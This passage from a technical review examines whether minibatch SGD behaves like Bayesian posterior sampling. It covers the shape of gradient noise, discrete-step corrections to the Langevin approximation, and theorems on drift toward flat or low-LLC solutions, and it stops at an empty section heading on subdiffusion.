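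A similar result holds for regression. Each example's gradient is its residual multiplied by the gradient of the prediction. If the size of the residuals is unrelated to the inputs, C is the mean squared residual times the average outer product of the prediction gradients, which is roughly the Hessian A. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) therefore finds that C is approximately 2L(w₀)A near a minimum w₀, so the noise is proportional to both the remaining loss and the curvature.

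*A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) compared the two matrices entry by entry in a three-layer network for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST). The matrices agreed well near critical points, especially in the flat directions.

### Where the proportionality breaks down

The Fisher argument assumes that a model fits its training data about as well as its own predictions imply, but large networks often fit better than that. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) argues that, for a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the Fisher argument requires every training example to have zero gradient, which happens only as the weights go to infinity. The paper instead reports a superlinear relationship, in which noise falls off faster than curvature in the flat directions.

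When a model fits every example exactly, minibatch noise vanishes at the solution. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed this case for linear regression, where the stationary distribution can shrink to a point while the posterior on the same data keeps a positive width. The noise covariance also cannot be proportional to the Hessian at a saddle point, because the Hessian has negative eigenvalues there and a covariance matrix never does.

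At a degenerate minimum, the noise can vanish together with the curvature. Suppose a model predicts w² for every example, and the training targets have mean 0 and variance 1. With the loss ½(y − w²)², the excess loss is w⁴/2. A single example's gradient is 2w³ − 2wy, with variance 4w², which is zero at the minimum. Close to the minimum, each SGD update with learning rate η and batch size B multiplies w by about 1 + 2ηȳ, where ȳ is the average target in the batch. The logarithm of this factor averages about −2η²/B, so w shrinks towards zero, whereas the posterior for 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.07. SGD can therefore become stuck at degenerate points (later simulations show it stalling on degenerate lines) because the noise vanishes there, not because of the volume of good weights nearby.

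### The spread of SGD around a minimum

With C = A, as the previous section showed, SGD's stationary covariance Σ around a quadratic minimum is (η/2B)I, the same in every direction. In a direction of curvature a, the ratio of SGD's variance to the posterior's is ηna/(2B). SGD's distribution is therefore wider than the posterior where a is above 2B/(ηn) and narrower where it is below.

With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 32 and 60,000 examples, SGD's variance matches the posterior's at a curvature of about 0.011. In a steep direction with curvature 6, SGD's standard deviation is 24 times the posterior's. In a flat direction with curvature 0.000001, it is about a hundredth of the posterior's, unless the prior confines the posterior. Changing the learning rate only changes the curvature at which the variances match. Matching the posterior in the flat direction would require a learning rate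 above 1,000, but gradient descent becomes unstable in the steep direction at about 0.33.

SGD also needs about 1/(2ηa) steps, or five million in the flat direction, to reach even this limited spread. If noise grew faster than linearly with curvature, the spread in that direction would be even narrower.

This matters for whether SGD prefers low-RLCT regions, because the posterior favours degenerate solutions because of the volume it covers in their flat directions. Posterior samples have an average excess loss of about λ/n, which depends on the LLC. With Hessian-shaped noise, SGD has an average excess loss of ½Tr(AΣ) = ηTr(A)/(4B), which depends on the sum of the curvatures. A minimum with curvatures 1 and 1 has an LLC of 1, and a valley with curvatures 2 and 0 has an LLC of 1/2, but SGD has the same average excess loss in both. Such noise can therefore favour flatness, as measured by the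 trace of the Hessian, without favouring a low LLC.

### Detailed balance and probability currents

A stationary distribution need not be one in which nothing flows. The probability current J(w) gives the net flow of runs through each point, and for SGD in continuous time it is

J = −p∇U − (η/2B) ∇·(Cp)

The distribution is stationary if as many runs enter each region as leave it, which means ∇·J = 0. Langevin dynamics also satisfies detailed balance, the stronger condition that J = 0 at every point, so equal numbers of runs cross in each direction between any two neighbouring regions. Traffic on a roundabout can be stationary without detailed balance, because the number of cars on each stretch can stay the same while they all travel the same way round.

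In a two-dimensional example, a valley has curvature 1 horizontally and 4 vertically, and the noise has equal variance on both axes with a correlation of 0.8. Most kicks therefore push a run either up and to the right or down and to the left. After a kick up and to the right, the run falls back quickly in the vertical direction and slowly in the horizontal one, so it leaves the minimum along the diagonal and returns along the horizontal axis. The opposite route, out along the axis and back along the diagonal, is rarer, so averaging over many runs gives a clockwise current. Solving the equations for this case gives a period of about 5/η steps, where η is the learning rate, or about 50 steps at η = 0.1.

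Isotropic noise produces no current. In a quadratic valley, noise with the same principal axes as the Hessian produces none either. Noise exactly proportional to the Hessian therefore distorts the distribution there without making it circulate.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, worked out a general theory of both effects. Assuming that SGD has a unique stationary distribution p, they define a potential

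Φ(w) = −(η/2B) log p(w)

and show that SGD in continuous time steadily lowers the free energy

E[Φ(w)] − (η/2B) × entropy

until it reaches p. That alone says little, since any distribution minimises an expression of this kind if its own log density supplies the potential. The substantive result is that Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is isotropic and constant. With other noise, SGD performs a kind of Bayesian inference for a different loss, and its most likely weights need not be minima of the loss that it trains on. For the quadratic valley with C = A, Φ is ½‖w‖², a perfectly round bowl. It retains nothing of the valley's shape, including which directions are nearly flat.

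Chaudhari and Soatto split the gradient into a part that corresponds to Φ and a remaining force that drives the circulation. They assume that this force has zero divergence. They illustrate its effect with a potential that has wells at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a saddle between them, adding a rotating force that leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. When the force is strong, the paths loop around the saddle. But they built this force by hand and kept the noise isotropic, so the total force is not the gradient of any loss function. The example therefore doesn't show that circulation happens in networks.

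Their measurements of the noise are stronger evidence. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR image datasets, the rank of the noise covariance was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, so the noise was confined to few directions and far from isotropic. The rank hardly changed between 20% of the way through training and the end.

The evidence for loops is weaker. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network for 100,000 passes through the data and discarded the first 1,000. They found that the movement of the weights had low-frequency components and correlations over long delays, which they interpret as signs of closed loops. But slow relaxation in flat directions also produces long correlations. The full gradient was also still shrinking during the run, by a factor of about three, so part of the signal may come from unfinished training.

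Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, ran samplers on three ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, adding gradient noise of a chosen shape and measuring the squared bias in the samples' second moments. On the Rosenbrock distribution, a curved valley, SGLD's squared bias was 0.005 with isotropic noise, 0.085 with noise of unequal size across coordinates, and 0.079 with noise that varied from place to place. On a funnel-shaped target, however, SGLD did better with unequal noise than with isotropic noise. For their own sampler, which relies on gradient noise alone, rescaling each coordinate by its estimated noise reduced the squared bias on the Rosenbrock target from 0.302 to 0.046.

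### What finite steps add

The calculations so far treat SGD as a continuous process. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, start instead from the discrete update. They write down the exact rule that turns the distribution of weights at one step into the distribution at the next, and expand it in powers of the learning rate. In one dimension, if D is the variance of the minibatch gradient, their discrete Fokker-Planck equation is

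pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η (L′pₜ)′ + ½η² [(D + L′²) pₜ]″ + terms of order η³

where primes denote derivatives with respect to the weight. The usual Langevin equation has D in the last bracket but lacks L′², the squared gradient of the full loss. A step has mean −ηL′ and variance η²D, so its mean square is η²(D + L′²). The continuous approximation keeps one part of this and drops the other, although both are of order η².

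A toy model shows that the omission can matter. Each batch has a loss Gθ + ½Hθ², where the slope G has mean 0 and variance d, and the curvature H has mean h and variance Γ. The average loss is a simple bowl, but its steepness varies from batch to batch. An SGD step changes θ to (1 − ηH)θ − ηG. Once the mean of θ has settled at zero, the variance V therefore obeys

Vₜ₊₁ = [1 − 2ηh + η²(h² + Γ)] Vₜ + η²d

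SGD's variance stays finite only if ηΓ < 2h − ηh², whereas the Langevin approximation requires only ηΓ < 2h. With η = 0.1, h = 5 and Γ = 85, Langevin theory predicts a stable variance of 0.067d, but SGD's actual variance grows by 10% at every step. Restoring the squared gradient to the noise term of the continuous equation gives the correct condition.

When steps are small, the two theories disagree about stability only in a narrow range of Γ. The width of this range, relative to the Langevin limit, is ηh/2, which is half a percent at ηh = 0.01. The squared-gradient correction therefore mainly affects steep directions.

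Assuming that minibatch noise is roughly proportional to the Hessian, Ignashin and colleagues predict how the variance of the weights behaves near a critical point. It levels off at nearly the same value in all steep directions, but grows in proportion to the number of steps in nearly flat ones. They observed both behaviours in a 386-parameter network for handwritten digits, by starting 1,000 runs from the same trained weights, and in a 960-parameter language model trained on a letter-shifting task with Shakespeare's text.

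Researchers have concluded from experiments that SGD has no stationary distribution in the flat directions. The experiments cannot distinguish this from a stationary distribution that takes very long to reach, since the spread would grow the same way at first in a direction of small positive curvature. A Langevin sampler that starts from a single point also spreads linearly in flat directions until the curvature or the prior stops it. SGD spreads more slowly because its noise is weak in those directions.

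In a larger language model, with 6.6 million parameters, Ignashin and colleagues could measure only the 20 steepest directions. At a learning rate of 0.001, the Langevin and discrete predictions for the final variance agreed to within 3%. At 0.01, the Langevin prediction was about 23% below the measured value. The term dropped in the Langevin approximation accounts for this gap, since it should cause an error of about 25% at curvatures near 50. The measured variance was also nearly independent of curvature, as Hessian-shaped noise implies. But this is a weak test of whether the variance differs from the posterior's, because the curvatures ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8, and the posterior's variance would change by a fifth over that range.

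Finite steps can also make SGD favour some equally good weights over others. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, show that SGD follows, to first order in η, the gradient flow of a modified loss

L(w) + (η/4) E‖ĝ(w)‖²

where ĝ is the minibatch gradient. At a minimum the added term is ηTr(C)/(4B), so it penalises noisy places. In a ReLU network, rescaling the weights of neighbouring layers leaves L unchanged but alters the penalty. Without weight decay, the modified loss is lowest where every layer has the same mean squared gradient. Weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, instead favours layers with equal squared weights. Training with both leads to a compromise that depends on the learning rate, which does not appear in the posterior at all.

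### When the continuous approximation is good enough

One reply to these objections is that the errors may be too small to matter at ordinary settings. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, devised a practical test of this. Simulating the continuous process directly would require the full gradient and noise covariance at a great many tiny steps. Their algorithm, SVAG, shrinks the learning rate by a factor l and combines two independent batches with weights

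(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2

The weights add up to one, so the average gradient is unchanged, but the noise variance is l times larger. This offsets the smaller steps, so the noise per unit of time stays the same. With l = 1 the algorithm is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it approaches the continuous process.

Li and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves for values of l from 1 to 32 were close together. With a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, the curves converged to one that differed from SGD's, so the approximation failed. Both experiments used the same ratio of learning rate to batch size.

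They also found a condition that predicts the failure in networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of the weights. If the squared norm of the full gradient exceeds the total variance of the minibatch gradient at equilibrium, SGD and the continuous process must differ by a factor of more than √2 in weight size, gradient size or noise. These two quantities correspond to L′² and D in Ignashin and colleagues' equation. Large batches reduce D, so omitting L′² is more serious when batches are large.

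These results support the continuous approximation at common settings, but not the distribution claim. Li and colleagues tested a process with SGD's own noise covariance, which varies with the weights. Even if that process describes SGD perfectly, its stationary distribution is not the posterior unless the noise has the right shape. Their experiments compared accuracies, and two very different distributions over weights can have the same accuracy. Their theorem covers a fixed span of training time, so it does not guarantee agreement in the long run. The usual mathematical standard for small learning rates is even weaker, since gradient flow with no noise can meet it, according to *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024).

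Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, directly studied the long-run behaviour of training. Normalisation layers can make a network's output independent of the length of its weight vector. The gradient is then always perpendicular to the weights, so noisy steps lengthen the vector while weight decay shortens it, and these effects balance at a predictable radius. If the noise is isotropic on the sphere of that radius, the stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−L/T), as in Langevin dynamics.

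They tested the theory on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 parameters, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate η and weight decay κ. The radius followed the prediction except when both were large. They also estimated the entropy S of the weights from 1,000 snapshots per run. To within about 3%, it satisfied the relation

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log κ = (d − 1)/2

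This is good evidence that the runs settled into stationary distributions that depend smoothly on the training settings, but it does little to identify those distributions. The theory implies that the distribution of directions depends on η and κ only through their product. Any distribution of directions with that property would pass the test, because its entropy cancels out of the left side and the predicted radius alone gives (d − 1)/2. Sadrtdinov and colleagues accept that real minibatch noise is anisotropic, so for real networks they replace the loss with Chaudhari and Soatto's potential Φ, which has no explicit formula here. They deliberately chose a narrow network because wider ones can fit all the data and then converge to a minimum at small learning rates.

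### Heavy tails

A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme values far more probability than a Gaussian does. Some researchers have argued that minibatch gradients have heavy tails, in which case Brownian motion would be the wrong model of the noise. Li and colleagues proved that one widely used measurement method can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. When they replaced minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for gradient descent without noise. Accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the covariance of the noise and very little on other features of its distribution.

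The weights can have heavy tails even if the gradient noise is Gaussian. In the toy model with random curvature, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηH, and several large factors in a row can carry θ far from the minimum. With the numbers given earlier, the logarithm of the factor's size is negative on average, so most runs stay close to the minimum. But rare excursions make the variance infinite. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien prove that such heavy tails arise in least-squares regression and depend on the step size. The posterior for linear regression with Gaussian noise has no such tails.

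### Shuffling, momentum, Adam and learning-rate decay

Most training runs shuffle the data and use every example once per pass, instead of drawing each batch independently. If the weights barely move during a pass, the batch errors add up to zero over that pass, so later batches tend to cancel earlier errors. In *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kühn and Rosenow (2023) calculated the effect for SGD with momentum on a quadratic loss. In directions above a certain curvature, the weights have the same variance as with independent batches. In flatter directions the variance is much smaller, so shuffling further narrows SGD's distribution in the directions where it was already too narrow. Ignashin and colleagues also measured a much lower variance with shuffled data in their 386-parameter network.

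Momentum raises the temperature, as the previous section explained, but does not correct the shape of the distribution. It also gives the process a velocity. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) solved this case for linear regression and found currents that make position and velocity oscillate. It found matching behaviour in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The network's weights kept moving long after its performance had levelled off, a slow diffusion that a later section discusses.

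Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by its recent root-mean-square size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is about √(c/B), where c is the variance of single-example gradients in that coordinate. It falls with the square root of the batch size, which is why *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) recommends increasing Adam's learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and not in direct proportion as for SGD. Suppose that the noise is proportional to the Hessian and that the principal axes of both coincide with the coordinates. Solving for the stationary variance then puts Adam halfway between SGD and the posterior:

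| Distribution | Variance in a direction of curvature a | Standard deviation at a = 0.01 relative to a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 1/(na) | 10 |
| SGD with isotropic noise | ηc/(2Ba) | 10 |
| SGD with C = A | η/(2B) | 1 |
| Adam with C = A | η/(2√(Ba)) | 3.2 |

In a real network the principal axes rarely coincide with individual weights, so Adam's correction is less complete than this.

As the learning rate decays to zero, SGD's temperature falls to zero with it, unlike SGLD's. Each SGD run then settles at a point or stops moving, so the final weights cannot show a posterior's spread within a valley. The valley they end up in depends on the earlier part of training, when the learning rate was high enough for runs to cross barriers.

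## Theorems about motion among zero-loss solutions

The claim that SGD prefers low-RLCT regions compares solutions with equal loss. Suppose a training run has reached one solution, and a more degenerate one lies further along the same valley floor. The gradient is zero everywhere on the floor, so it cannot move the run toward the second solution. Gradient descent without noise stops where it first reaches the floor, and SGD with a very small learning rate initially does much the same. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) found that such SGD ended at the solution nearest to the starting weights, because a conserved quantity determined which solutions it could reach.

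Any systematic preference for a low LLC among these solutions must therefore come from noise acting over a much longer time. Several theorems describe the motion this noise causes. In them, V is the loss minus its minimum, so the best solutions form the set where V is zero, called the zero set.

### Why noise causes a drift

The loss V = ½a(x₁)x₂², with a(x₁) positive, has a valley whose floor is the line x₂ = 0, and a(x₁) is the curvature across it. The slope along the valley is ½a′(x₁)x₂², which is zero on the floor. But noise keeps pushing the parameters off the floor, and x₂² is positive on both sides, so the slope does not average to zero. The parameters therefore drift towards smaller a(x₁), where the valley is wider.

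Larsson writes Langevin dynamics as

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where B is Brownian motion. This is the earlier Langevin equation at temperature 1/β, with one unit of time equal to β of the old units. Setting β = n gives the posterior temperature. In the valley, x₂ then has variance 1/(βa), so the drift −½βa′x₂² averages to −a′/(2a). The width of the valley is proportional to a^(−1/2), so this drift is exactly the derivative of the log of the width. Langevin noise pushes a run towards places with more low-loss volume around them, which the posterior also favours.

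### Larsson's theorem for singular zero sets

Larsson considers any nonnegative analytic V and asks what happens, as β goes to infinity, to a run that starts on the zero set. Points of the zero set with the same LLC λ and multiplicity m form a stratum. One stratum is deeper than another if it has a lower λ, or the same λ and a higher m. A bounded region contains only finitely many strata. In Levine's example of how extra degeneracy arises in a network, a column of one weight matrix is zero, so the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can change freely.

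The theorem concerns Dirichlet forms. A Dirichlet form measures how quickly a random process evens out differences in a function of its position, and it determines the process. For Langevin dynamics it is

E_β(f, g) = ∫ ∇f · ∇g exp(−βV) dx

This integral shrinks as β grows, because the volume of low-loss weights shrinks. Larsson multiplies it by β^λ (log β)^(1−m) to compensate. For smooth functions f and g that vanish near all deeper strata and have gradients tangent to the stratum (λ, m), the result converges to

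∫ ∇f · ∇g dμ

where the integral runs over the stratum and the measure μ gives the relative amount of low-loss volume around each of its points. Larsson proves that this limit, after a standard completion, is again a Dirichlet form. It therefore defines a continuous random process on the stratum.

That process can leave its stratum only at the edge. Every edge point inside the region belongs to a deeper stratum, because solutions near any given solution are at most as degenerate as it is. A path can therefore run from less degenerate solutions into a more degenerate one, where the deeper stratum's process would then govern the motion. This suggests that a run moves through successively deeper strata until it can go no further.

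The measure μ also indicates how strong the pull is. In the coordinates of Hironaka's theorem, let y be the distance to a deeper stratum with LLC λ′. The density of μ contains the factor |y|^(−p), with

p = 1 + (λ/λ′ − 1)(h + 1)

where h is the exponent in the volume factor for that coordinate. If λ′ is less than λ, then p exceeds 1 and the integral of |y|^(−p) near y = 0 is infinite. The corresponding drift also grows without limit as the run approaches, which Larsson interprets as a pull strong enough to hold it there.

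### A worked example

Larsson illustrates the idea with V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂). With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, the loss is x₁⁴x₂², which is the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴ with the weights swapped. The zero set is again the two coordinate axes. The LLC is 1/4 on the vertical axis, including the origin, and 1/2 on the rest of the horizontal axis. Suppose the run starts on the horizontal axis at x₁ = 1.

For large β, x₂ moves much faster than x₁. While x₁ barely changes, x₂ settles into a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(2βx₁⁴). The average of βV = βx₁⁴x₂² is therefore 1/2, wherever the run is on the horizontal axis.

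The drift of the slow variable is −β ∂V/∂x₁ = −4βV/x₁. Replacing βV by its average gives

dx₁ = −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB

The coefficient 2 is the ratio of the two LLCs, as the formula for p predicts when h = 0. Under this equation, x₁² falls at an average rate of 2, so the run reaches the origin, where it meets the vertical axis, after half a unit of time on average.

On the vertical axis, x₁ becomes the fast variable and x₂ has a drift of −1/(2x₂). This pull is too weak to hold the run at the origin. In the limit of infinite β, the run continues along the vertical axis forever. It has moved from solutions with an LLC of 1/2 to solutions with an LLC of 1/4 without climbing a loss barrier.

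If k₁ equals k₂, both axes have the same LLC, but the origin has multiplicity 2. The drift along either axis is then −1/x, which is just strong enough to stop the run at the origin and hold it there.

At finite β, the sampler can escape the trap. A Langevin sampler on the square from −1 to 1, with β = 10,000, would still spend about 5% of its time on the horizontal axis more than 1/2 from the vertical axis. For SGLD at the posterior temperature, one unit of Larsson's time is n/η steps, where η is the learning rate. With 60,000 examples, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.001, getting from x₁ = 1 to the origin takes about 30 million steps on average, or 16,000 passes through the data. SGD with isotropic noise at a temperature of 1/640, as in the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.1, would need only about 3,200 steps, but its preference for the lower LLC would be weaker.

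The limiting process favours lower LLCs along its path, but it does not always reach the stratum with the lowest LLC. Suppose V = x₁⁴(x₁ − 1)⁶x₂². The horizontal axis now connects two vertical lines, one at x₁ = 0 with an LLC of 1/4 and one at x₁ = 1 with an LLC of 1/6, which is the RLCT. Of the runs that start halfway between the lines, 34% reach x₁ = 0 first. In the limiting process they stay there, although the posterior concentrates on the line at x₁ = 1. At finite β they could still cross over, and the time this takes should grow only as a power of β because no barrier separates the lines.

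### What Larsson leaves unproved

Larsson's theory also covers connected sets of local minima and training with weight decay, which adds a pull towards zero weights along the stratum. Several steps between the theorem and a statement about SGD are still missing:

- *Weak convergence.* Larsson proves that the Dirichlet forms converge for suitable test functions, which identifies a candidate for the limit. It remains open whether the random paths of Langevin dynamics converge to that candidate.
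- *Joining the strata.* Each stratum has its own limiting process, but Larsson has not combined them into a single process on the whole zero set. It is also unproved that the measure μ becomes infinite near every edge point, so the permanent trapping is a heuristic conclusion in general.
- *Other noise.* The proof relies on detailed balance, which general minibatch noise breaks. Larsson singles out noise with a covariance equal to the Hessian as an important open case.
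- *Non-analytic losses.* Networks with ReLU activations would need a separate theory.
- *The expected loss.* The mismatch between the training loss and the expected loss, described earlier, remains.

### Solutions with a barrier between them

Larsson's process moves within a connected zero set. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculated how long Langevin dynamics takes to move between two disconnected parts. They assume an analytic loss on a d-dimensional torus, so that the weights cannot escape to infinity. They also assume that the easiest route between the parts crosses a single ordinary saddle, at height h above zero loss. At a low temperature T, the average time to cross is approximately

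C · T^(λ − d/2) · (log(1/T))^(m−1) · exp(h/T)

where λ is the smallest LLC in the part where the run starts, m is its multiplicity, and C is a constant that they give explicitly.

The proof expresses this time as the unnormalised mass that the stationary distribution places around the starting part, divided by the capacity of the saddle, which measures how easily probability flows across it. A lower LLC increases the mass, so the run stays longer. If two starting parts differ by 1/4 in LLC and are otherwise alike, a run at T = 1/10,000 stays ten times as long near the one with the lower LLC.

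However, the exponential factor can make such a preference irrelevant to training. For the earlier two-basin loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ at T = 1/10,000, the same calculation gives an average stay 29 times as long in the quartic basin as in the quadratic one, which matches the posterior odds. But the barrier between the basins is 1.4 high, so both times contain a factor of about exp(14,000), and no feasible run would cross the barrier even once.

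Wang and Zhu also note that separate parts of the zero set can represent the same function, so a transition between them need not change what the network does. Extending their formula to SGD would require bounding the effects of SGD's varying noise and the error of the continuous-time approximation over the whole waiting time.

### Smooth zero sets and flatness

In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) prove the first general limit theorem for SGD near a zero set, under stronger assumptions about the set's shape. They assume that the local minima form a smooth manifold and that the Hessian has the same rank M at all of them, so the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the manifold. They show that SGD, observed over a number of steps proportional to 1/η², converges to a diffusion on the manifold as η goes to zero. Unlike Larsson's result, this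 is convergence of the iterates themselves, and it allows any noise covariance that varies smoothly with the weights.

The number of steps follows from the mechanism in the valley example. Near the manifold, the noise gives the weights a variance of order η across the valley within about 1/η steps. This variance causes a drift of order η² per step along the valley, so SGD takes about 1/η² steps to move a distance that does not vanish with the learning rate. At such small learning rates, SGD would need exponentially many steps to jump to another basin.

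The covariance of the noise determines where the drift leads:

- *Isotropic noise* produces Brownian motion along the manifold and a drift that lowers the log of the product of the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. This agrees with the valley calculation above.
- *Label noise* means adding a fresh random error to each training label at every step. If the network fits the original labels exactly, the gradient noise covariance is cH for some constant c, where H is the Hessian. The motion along the manifold is then deterministic in the limit, with velocity −(c/4) times the gradient of Tr(H) along the manifold.

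Both drifts favour flatter minima, but neither can favour a lower LLC. With M curved directions and no other degeneracy across the manifold, the loss near every minimum is a sum of M squares in suitable coordinates. The volume of weights with loss below ε therefore scales as ε^(M/2), so the LLC is M/2 everywhere. Changing the curvatures changes only the constant in front of ε^(M/2), which affects the bounded term in the free energy but not the λ log n term.

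Li, Wang and Arora apply their theorem to a linear model with coefficients uⱼ² − vⱼ² in d dimensions, of which only κ should be nonzero. They prove that SGD with label noise recovers the right coefficients when the number of examples is proportional to κ log d. Gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number proportional to d. The flattest solution lies on the boundary of their manifold, where many weights are zero and the Hessian loses rank, so they needed a separate argument to prove that SGD converges to it. Lower rank permits a lower LLC but does not guarantee one. For the loss a²b², the Hessian has rank 1 on the axes and rank 0 where they cross, but the LLC is 1/2 at all of these points.

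### Label noise without a smooth manifold

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, do not require a smooth zero set. They assume that near the global minima, the loss is at most a constant times a power of the gradient's length, with an exponent above 1. Every analytic loss on a bounded region satisfies a condition of this kind, including losses with singular zero sets. From a start near zero loss, they prove that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of

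L(w) + (ησ²/B) R(w)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, B is the batch size and L is the training loss. With Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ, the penalty is

R(w) = −(1/2η) Σ log(1 − ηhᵢ/2)

which is close to Tr(H)/4 when η is small. At large learning rates it penalises the largest curvatures more than in proportion.

Damian and colleagues tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They started from two solutions that classified every training image correctly but had test accuracies of 76% and 48%. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels during further training moved the network to flatter solutions. Its test accuracy matched that of ordinary SGD from the first start and came within 1% of it from the second. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell. They did not measure the LLC, so the experiment supports only a preference for flatness.

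In the idealised theory, ordinary minibatch SGD would have stayed at both starting points because its noise vanishes there. If some error remains and the noise is roughly proportional to the Hessian, the label-noise results apply approximately. But Damian and colleagues show that SGD with a general noise covariance need not lower any fixed penalty, and they construct an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

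### When flatness and the LLC disagree

Flatness and a low LLC often point in the same direction. In the worked example x₁⁴x₂², the Hessian trace on the horizontal axis is 2x₁⁴, so label noise also pushes a run towards the origin. With a noise covariance of 2H, the limiting equation of Li, Wang and Arora is

dx₁/dt = −4x₁³

The pull toward the origin now weakens as the run approaches it, whereas under Langevin noise it grows without limit. Starting from x₁ = 1, the run takes 12.4 units of time to reach x₁ = 0.1 and never reaches the origin. (One unit here is 1/η² steps.) The Langevin run reached the origin after half a unit on average.

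In other cases the two preferences conflict. Adding a third weight to the example gives

V = x₁⁴x₂² + 2x₃²/(1 + x₁²)

A model with two training examples and squared error can have exactly this loss. The loss is zero along the x₁-axis. The LLC there is 1, except at the origin, where it is 3/4. The Hessian trace is 2x₁⁴ + 4/(1 + x₁²), which equals 4 at the origin and reaches its minimum of about 3.16 at x₁ = ±0.68.

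Under label noise, a run that starts anywhere else on the axis moves to one of these two minima and stays there. If it starts near the origin, it moves away from the solution with the lower LLC. Langevin noise produces a drift of −2/x₁ + x₁/(1 + x₁²), which points towards the origin from everywhere on the axis. The two algorithms have the same loss and zero set, so only the shape of the noise determines which solution they reach.

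### SGD on an identity task

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a case where it is possible to observe and predict which solution SGD reaches. They trained a two-layer linear network to copy its input, with random noise in the labels and fresh data at every step. The network computes (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, where I is the identity matrix. Every pair of weight matrices for which (I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I minimizes the expected loss. These pairs form a smooth manifold with a constant LLC, so a preference for low LLC would not favor any of them over the others.

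In one dimension, the solutions form the hyperbola uv = 1, with u = 1 + w₁ and v = 1 + w₂. SGD quickly reached the hyperbola and then drifted along it to u = v = 1 or u = v = −1. These points minimise the expected squared gradient, which is 4(u² + 1/u²) on the hyperbola. Arditi and colleagues predicted this drift using the modified loss of Ziyin and colleagues, which penalises large minibatch gradients.

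In higher dimensions, the choice depends on the label noise. The singular values of the first layer, I + W₁, should be the fourth roots of the noise variances. If one output has 16 times the noise variance of another, the corresponding singular values differ by a factor of two. Trained networks closely matched the predictions. Weight decay moved the singular values closer to 1 but generally did not bring the weights to zero.

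The result changed when Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions the same. SGD then drove all the weights to zero, even without weight decay. In the one-dimensional version, SGD reached the flattest and least noisy solution this way without lowering the LLC. The excess loss near zero is the square of a nondegenerate quadratic form in four weights, so the LLC there is 1/2, the same as at every other solution. The move to zero looks like a preference for singular solutions because the Hessian vanishes there.

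Other work describes a similar attraction towards simpler networks. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) studies conditions under which gradient noise draws SGD towards invariant sets, regions that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD also slows down along degenerate directions, an effect absent in Langevin dynamics. Simpler networks can have lower LLCs, but the attraction again comes from vanishing noise, not volume.

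### The claims that the theorems support

| Result | Algorithm | Zero set | Bearing on the preference claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsson | Langevin dynamics; SGLD or isotropic-noise SGD in the small-step limit | Any analytic zero set | Supports it along connected solutions, if the candidate limit is correct |
| Wang and Zhu | Langevin dynamics | Two disconnected parts, one ordinary saddle | Proves longer stays at lower LLC, over exponentially long times |
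| Li, Wang and Arora | SGD with persistent noise and a vanishing learning rate | Smooth, with constant Hessian rank | None, because the LLC is constant |
| Damian and colleagues | SGD with label noise | May be singular | None directly; proves a preference for flatness |

Given enough time, Langevin dynamics satisfies the distribution claim by construction. Larsson's theorem and Wang and Zhu's theorem describe the motion that produces the distribution. Neither theorem extends the claim to SGD with minibatch noise.

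None of the four results establishes the function claim. Solutions with zero training loss agree on the training examples but may differ on other inputs, and the theorems describe how the weights move but don't count the functions those weights compute. Motion at constant loss has no bearing on the sequence claim.

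## A model of late training as diffusion through a porous medium

The theorems in the previous section either require Langevin noise or do not establish a preference for a low LLC. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model ordinary SGD in a way that addresses both the distribution claim and the preference claim. They compare late training to water seeping through soil. The low-loss weights are the pores, and the LLC measures how much room the pores provide. They conclude that within a region SGD settles into a tempered posterior, whose temperature depends on how easily SGD can move there.

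### Subdiffusion and traps

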